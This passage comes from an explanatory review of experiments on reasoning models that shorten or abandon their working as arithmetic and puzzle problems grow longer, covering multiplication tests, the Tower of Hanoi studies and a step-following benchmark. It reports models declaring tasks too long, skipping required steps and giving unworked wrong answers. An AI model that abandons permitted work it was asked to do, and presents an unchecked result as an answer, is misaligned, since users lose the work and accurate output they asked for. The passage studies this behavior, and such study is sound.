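The third prediction is that if a model can do the steps but doesn't, its accuracy should recover when the prompt requires every step. This instruction shouldn't change the slip rate unless it also makes the model check its work more.

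### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking tokens

In June 2025 Dalton tested the first prediction on multiplication. He gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet n×n problems of increasing length, with reasoning switched off and with several thinking budgets, and recorded accuracy, tokens used and response time.

Accuracy fell abruptly as the operands got longer. With a larger token budget, the fall came at longer operands, but the curve had much the same shape. The number of thinking tokens used rose with operand length at first, then dropped steeply. This pattern was clearest with a budget of 4,096 tokens, where use peaked at around 3,000. Results with the largest budget, about 16,000 tokens, departed somewhat from the pattern.

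If a token budget cut the model off, token use would level off near the limit rather than fall on harder problems. The drop is therefore what we would expect if the model abandoned the procedure, and independent slips don't explain it.

The experiment comes from one author's blog post, which doesn't give the number of problems at each operand length or describe what Claude wrote in the shorter attempts. The average attempt could have become shorter because every attempt shrank a little, or because a growing share stopped almost at once while the rest ran to full length, and only the second would clearly be giving up.

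Dalton was puzzled that the model was more accurate with a budget of 8,192 tokens than with 4,096, although it used fewer than 4,096 in both cases. He concluded that a larger budget can help even when the model doesn't use the extra tokens. If his figures are averages, a simpler explanation is that some attempts needed more than 4,096 tokens. For example, if half the attempts take 2,000 tokens and half take 6,000, the average is 4,000, but half of the attempts would exceed the smaller budget.

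Another possibility is that the budget affects how the model plans its working. DeepLearning.AI's article *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's budget as a rough target, and Dalton points out that outsiders don't know how the model keeps to it. If Claude has some information about its budget, it may begin a full calculation only when the budget has room for one. The smaller budgets were tight for long numbers, since Kreitner and colleagues recorded 5,000 tokens or more per calculation.

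### The puzzle study and a reply to it

Dalton was replicating *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple researchers that tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. Each model made 25 attempts per size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens where the paper reports one. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size. Around the same size, the models began to use fewer thinking tokens, although they were mostly well below the limit. This drop in token use was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

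In a widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the models had cut long answers short by choice. The reply focused on the Tower of Hanoi, where a solution for N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves. Lawsen quoted an output that another user had posted: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one.

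The reply is a poor source, however. The Decoder reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke filled with errors, and *Bluesky Thread* (2025) quotes Lawsen calling it "obvious satire". Claude Opus wrote most of the text. According to an early version, the token limit would stop the models at about seven disks, but this figure relied on the false assumption that they write out the whole list of moves again at every step. The corrected version allows ten tokens per move, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens, which is within the limit. Lawsen also admits that the test with short programs had too few trials to be statistically meaningful.

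Its best-known objection is correct. One of the puzzles has no solution for six or more pairs of people when the boat carries only three. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes and point out that the models already failed with three pairs.

In *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, Lawrence Chan (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test and read the outputs. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand. It gave the correct algorithm and then a wrong list of moves, without showing any working. Chan doesn't say how many outputs he read, but this is direct evidence that the model stopped carrying out the procedure.

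Stopping the procedure can't explain the whole fall in accuracy. In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing the Tower of Hanoi puzzle at eight disks, while Chan saw it stop carrying out the procedure at nine. Something else, perhaps ordinary slips, must have caused the first failures.

Shojaee and colleagues found that with ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 100. The models therefore went wrong long before they could have run out of tokens, though we would also expect early errors in a list written without working. With 12 disks, Claude sometimes failed before move 50. If each move had the same small chance of error, the first mistake should come after about the same number of moves in both puzzles. The earlier failures with 12 disks suggest that the model was working differently on the longer puzzle, although with 25 attempts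 per size the difference could be due to chance.

### Telling the model to do every step

The third prediction has only anecdotal support in multiplication. In an online discussion, one user described asking o3-mini, at its "high" reasoning setting, to explain a basic multiplication algorithm and then apply it to 13-digit numbers. The model wrote that carrying out all the shifts and multiplications would take a long time, and gave a wrong product. When the user told it to follow the algorithm even if that was time-consuming, it did so and gave the correct product.

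Another user reported similar behavior in DeepSeek-R1, which wrote that doing the sum by hand would take too long and began looking for a pattern in the numbers that would allow a shortcut.

The o3-mini result is striking because a 13×13 problem has 169 single-digit products, and o1 struggled beyond nine digits in Yuntian Deng's tests. But it is only one success after one failure, which could be chance. A model that gets such problems right 30% of the time, whatever the instruction, would fail and then succeed in about one in five pairs of attempts. The instruction was also not the only change, because the model had its first attempt in context when it made the second.

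By contrast, the reader who told o1 to use the grade-school method and show every carry reported that it failed every 6×6 problem. Requiring every step may help one model and hinder another, or the two users' results may be mostly due to chance.

A controlled version would need:

- the same random problems under both prompts, one neutral and one that requires every step, at several lengths on both sides of the drop
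- a new conversation for each attempt, so that the model can't learn from an earlier failure
- no tools, and a token budget large enough for the full working
- a count of the partial products in each attempt, and a record of which attempts reached the token limit

With 100 problems per prompt, a rise from 20% to 40% would be about three times the standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance. Counting the partial products matters as much as scoring the answers, because if accuracy rose while the number of partial products stayed the same, the instruction would have worked in some other way, such as by making the model check more carefully.

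No one seems to have published such a comparison for long multiplication. The closest experiment is in the Apple study, which added a solution algorithm to the prompt for two of the puzzles. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes, and the researchers take this as evidence that models have trouble executing steps as well as finding a strategy.

But the prompt only offered the algorithm ("You can use this algorithm as a scratchpad") and didn't require the model to complete every step. Chan adds that the models already knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so supplying it gave them no new information. The experiment shows that supplying a method doesn't help, but it doesn't show what would happen if a model that knows the method had to carry it out in full.

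### Missing steps in long procedures

In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models a simpler task than long multiplication and forbade them to skip steps. The models had to follow written procedures, each starting with two numbers, S1 and S2. Every later step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values, as in "S5 = S4 / S2", and the model has to return the last value.

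The 55,000 problems used procedures of 5 to 95 steps. The longest had about as many steps as a 9×9 or 10×10 multiplication. The researchers allowed 32,768 tokens per answer. If a model reached that limit without a correct answer, they ran the problem again with the limit raised to the longest text the model could handle.

Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95, a drop of 43 percentage points. The researchers then looked for four kinds of failure in the outputs:

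- **Missing answers.** The model never gives a result in the required format. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 points between the shortest and longest procedures.
- **Missing steps.** The output contains fewer numbered steps than the procedure. This became more common in all 15 models, by an average of 25 points.
- **Early answers.** The first answer appears near the start of the output, sometimes before any steps.
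- **Late corrections.** The first answer is wrong and a later one is right. This was very rare, and counting such answers as correct would raise average accuracy by only 0.03 points.

The table shows how differently the models failed. The last two columns give the change between 5-step and 95-step procedures.

| Model | Overall accuracy (%) | Rise in missing answers (points) | Rise in outputs with missing steps (points) |
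|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 56.6 | 12.5 | 12.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.3 | 12.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9 | 16.6 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 38.6 | 4.4 | 53.8 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 19.7 | 60.8 | 45.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Thinking comes closest to the pattern expected if a model abandons the procedure. It nearly always gave an answer, but on long procedures it left out steps far more often, and its accuracy fell by more than 55 points. It often gave its first answer within the first 100 to 200 tokens, too few to write out 95 steps.

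GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy also fell by more than 55 points, with hardly any rise in missing steps. It often showed no steps, even for short procedures, but was still the most accurate model overall, so a step missing from its output doesn't mean it skipped the calculation.

Conflicting instructions may have caused some of the gaps. The prompt tells the model to show every intermediate step, but also that the output "must contain only the tagged answer". A model that answered at once followed the second instruction and broke the first. The researchers counted steps by searching for the word "Step" and a number, so a model that changed its notation in a long procedure could also seem to skip steps. They think this is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because accuracy and the share of readable answers fell at the same time.

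Some of the lost accuracy is unrelated to skipped steps. In procedures made up only of multiplications, the median correct result was about 6 × 10³¹, and the model had to match it to three decimal places. For decimal inputs, the Python program that produced the answer key keeps only about 16 significant digits, so even an exact answer could have been marked wrong. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division.

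Average accuracy fell by another 24 points when steps could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. Long multiplication also requires retrieving earlier results.

One caption in the paper attributes the errors in long procedures mainly to incomplete execution, while the main text says only that arithmetic errors alone may not explain the decline. The figures support the more cautious claim. Missing answers can account for at most 25 of the 43 points, and the paper doesn't show how many of the outputs with missing steps would have been right if the model had completed those steps.

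The average curve doesn't show whether models stop carrying out the procedure either. An accuracy of 63% on five steps implies an error rate of about 9% per step. At that rate, almost no answers would be correct after 95 steps, but the models still got 20% right. Averaging over strong and weak models, and over easy and hard operations, would produce such a slow decline. A fair test would need a separate curve for each model and operation.

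### Why the working might get shorter

Shorter working on longer problems has at least four possible explanations, and they have different consequences for what a model can do.

The first is unwillingness, meaning the model can do the calculation but doesn't unless strongly prompted to. The word describes the model's behavior and needn't imply a motive. The o3-mini anecdote is the best example in multiplication.

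Learned brevity could be the cause of the unwillingness. Chan suggests that companies train reasoning models on hard math problems and programming tasks, where working through hundreds of steps by hand is rarely a good approach. A model trained this way would tend to look for a shortcut or write a program. If the habit is strong enough, an instruction may not override it. The models that Panda and colleagues tested left out more steps in longer procedures even though the prompt forbade skipping. This is weak evidence, however, because the instructions were contradictory.

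*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that limiting output tokens can also make accuracy on basic math drop suddenly. A hard limit doesn't make the working shorter, so it can't explain the falling part of Dalton's curve, but a limit that the model anticipates could. Lawsen similarly suggests that models may misjudge how much they can write and stop too soon.

Finally, the model may stop because a full attempt would probably fail. If it makes a slip in 0.5% of single-digit products, it has a 43% chance of completing a 13×13 problem without one, and a 13% chance at 20×20. Giving up would forfeit a fair chance of success at 13 digits but very little at much greater lengths. Slips would then be the underlying reason for the failure, and the short working would be a consequence. Chan sees Claude's behavior on the Tower of Hanoi as good judgment of this kind.

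The most informative experiment would be to retest a model on the problems where it cut its working short, this time telling it to complete every step and allowing plenty of tokens. If the model still skips steps, the tester could ask for one partial product per message and then for the additions. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Accuracy when the model completes every step | Effect of a larger budget alone |
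|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness | Recovers, and an instruction is enough | Little or none |
| Learned brevity | Recovers, but an instruction may not be enough | Little or none |
| Limit on output | Recovers if the budget is large enough | Longer working and higher accuracy |
| Correct estimate of failure | Stays low | Little or none |

Dalton's finding that a larger budget moved the drop to longer numbers suggests that a limit on output plays some role. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, because more than one could apply to the same model. For example, a budget might determine where accuracy starts to fall, while a learned habit determines what the model does beyond that point.

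To tell whether a model is unwilling to carry out the procedure or has learned to keep its solutions short, researchers would also have to compare the same model before and after training that rewards short solutions. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, but they could train an open one on long calculations and see whether its written steps stop getting shorter.

Newer models still write less on some harder problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compared failed attempts at math problems on four levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6's average fell from 101,700 tokens on the easiest level to 73,900 on the hardest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 31,300 to 19,900. The researchers' simplest interpretation is that the models give up on each line of reasoning sooner. Kimi K2.6 didn't follow the pattern, and its average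 over all attempts rose slightly. These problems have no fixed procedure, so a model may stop because it has run out of ideas. Long multiplication is a better test of whether a model will carry on, because the next step is always known.
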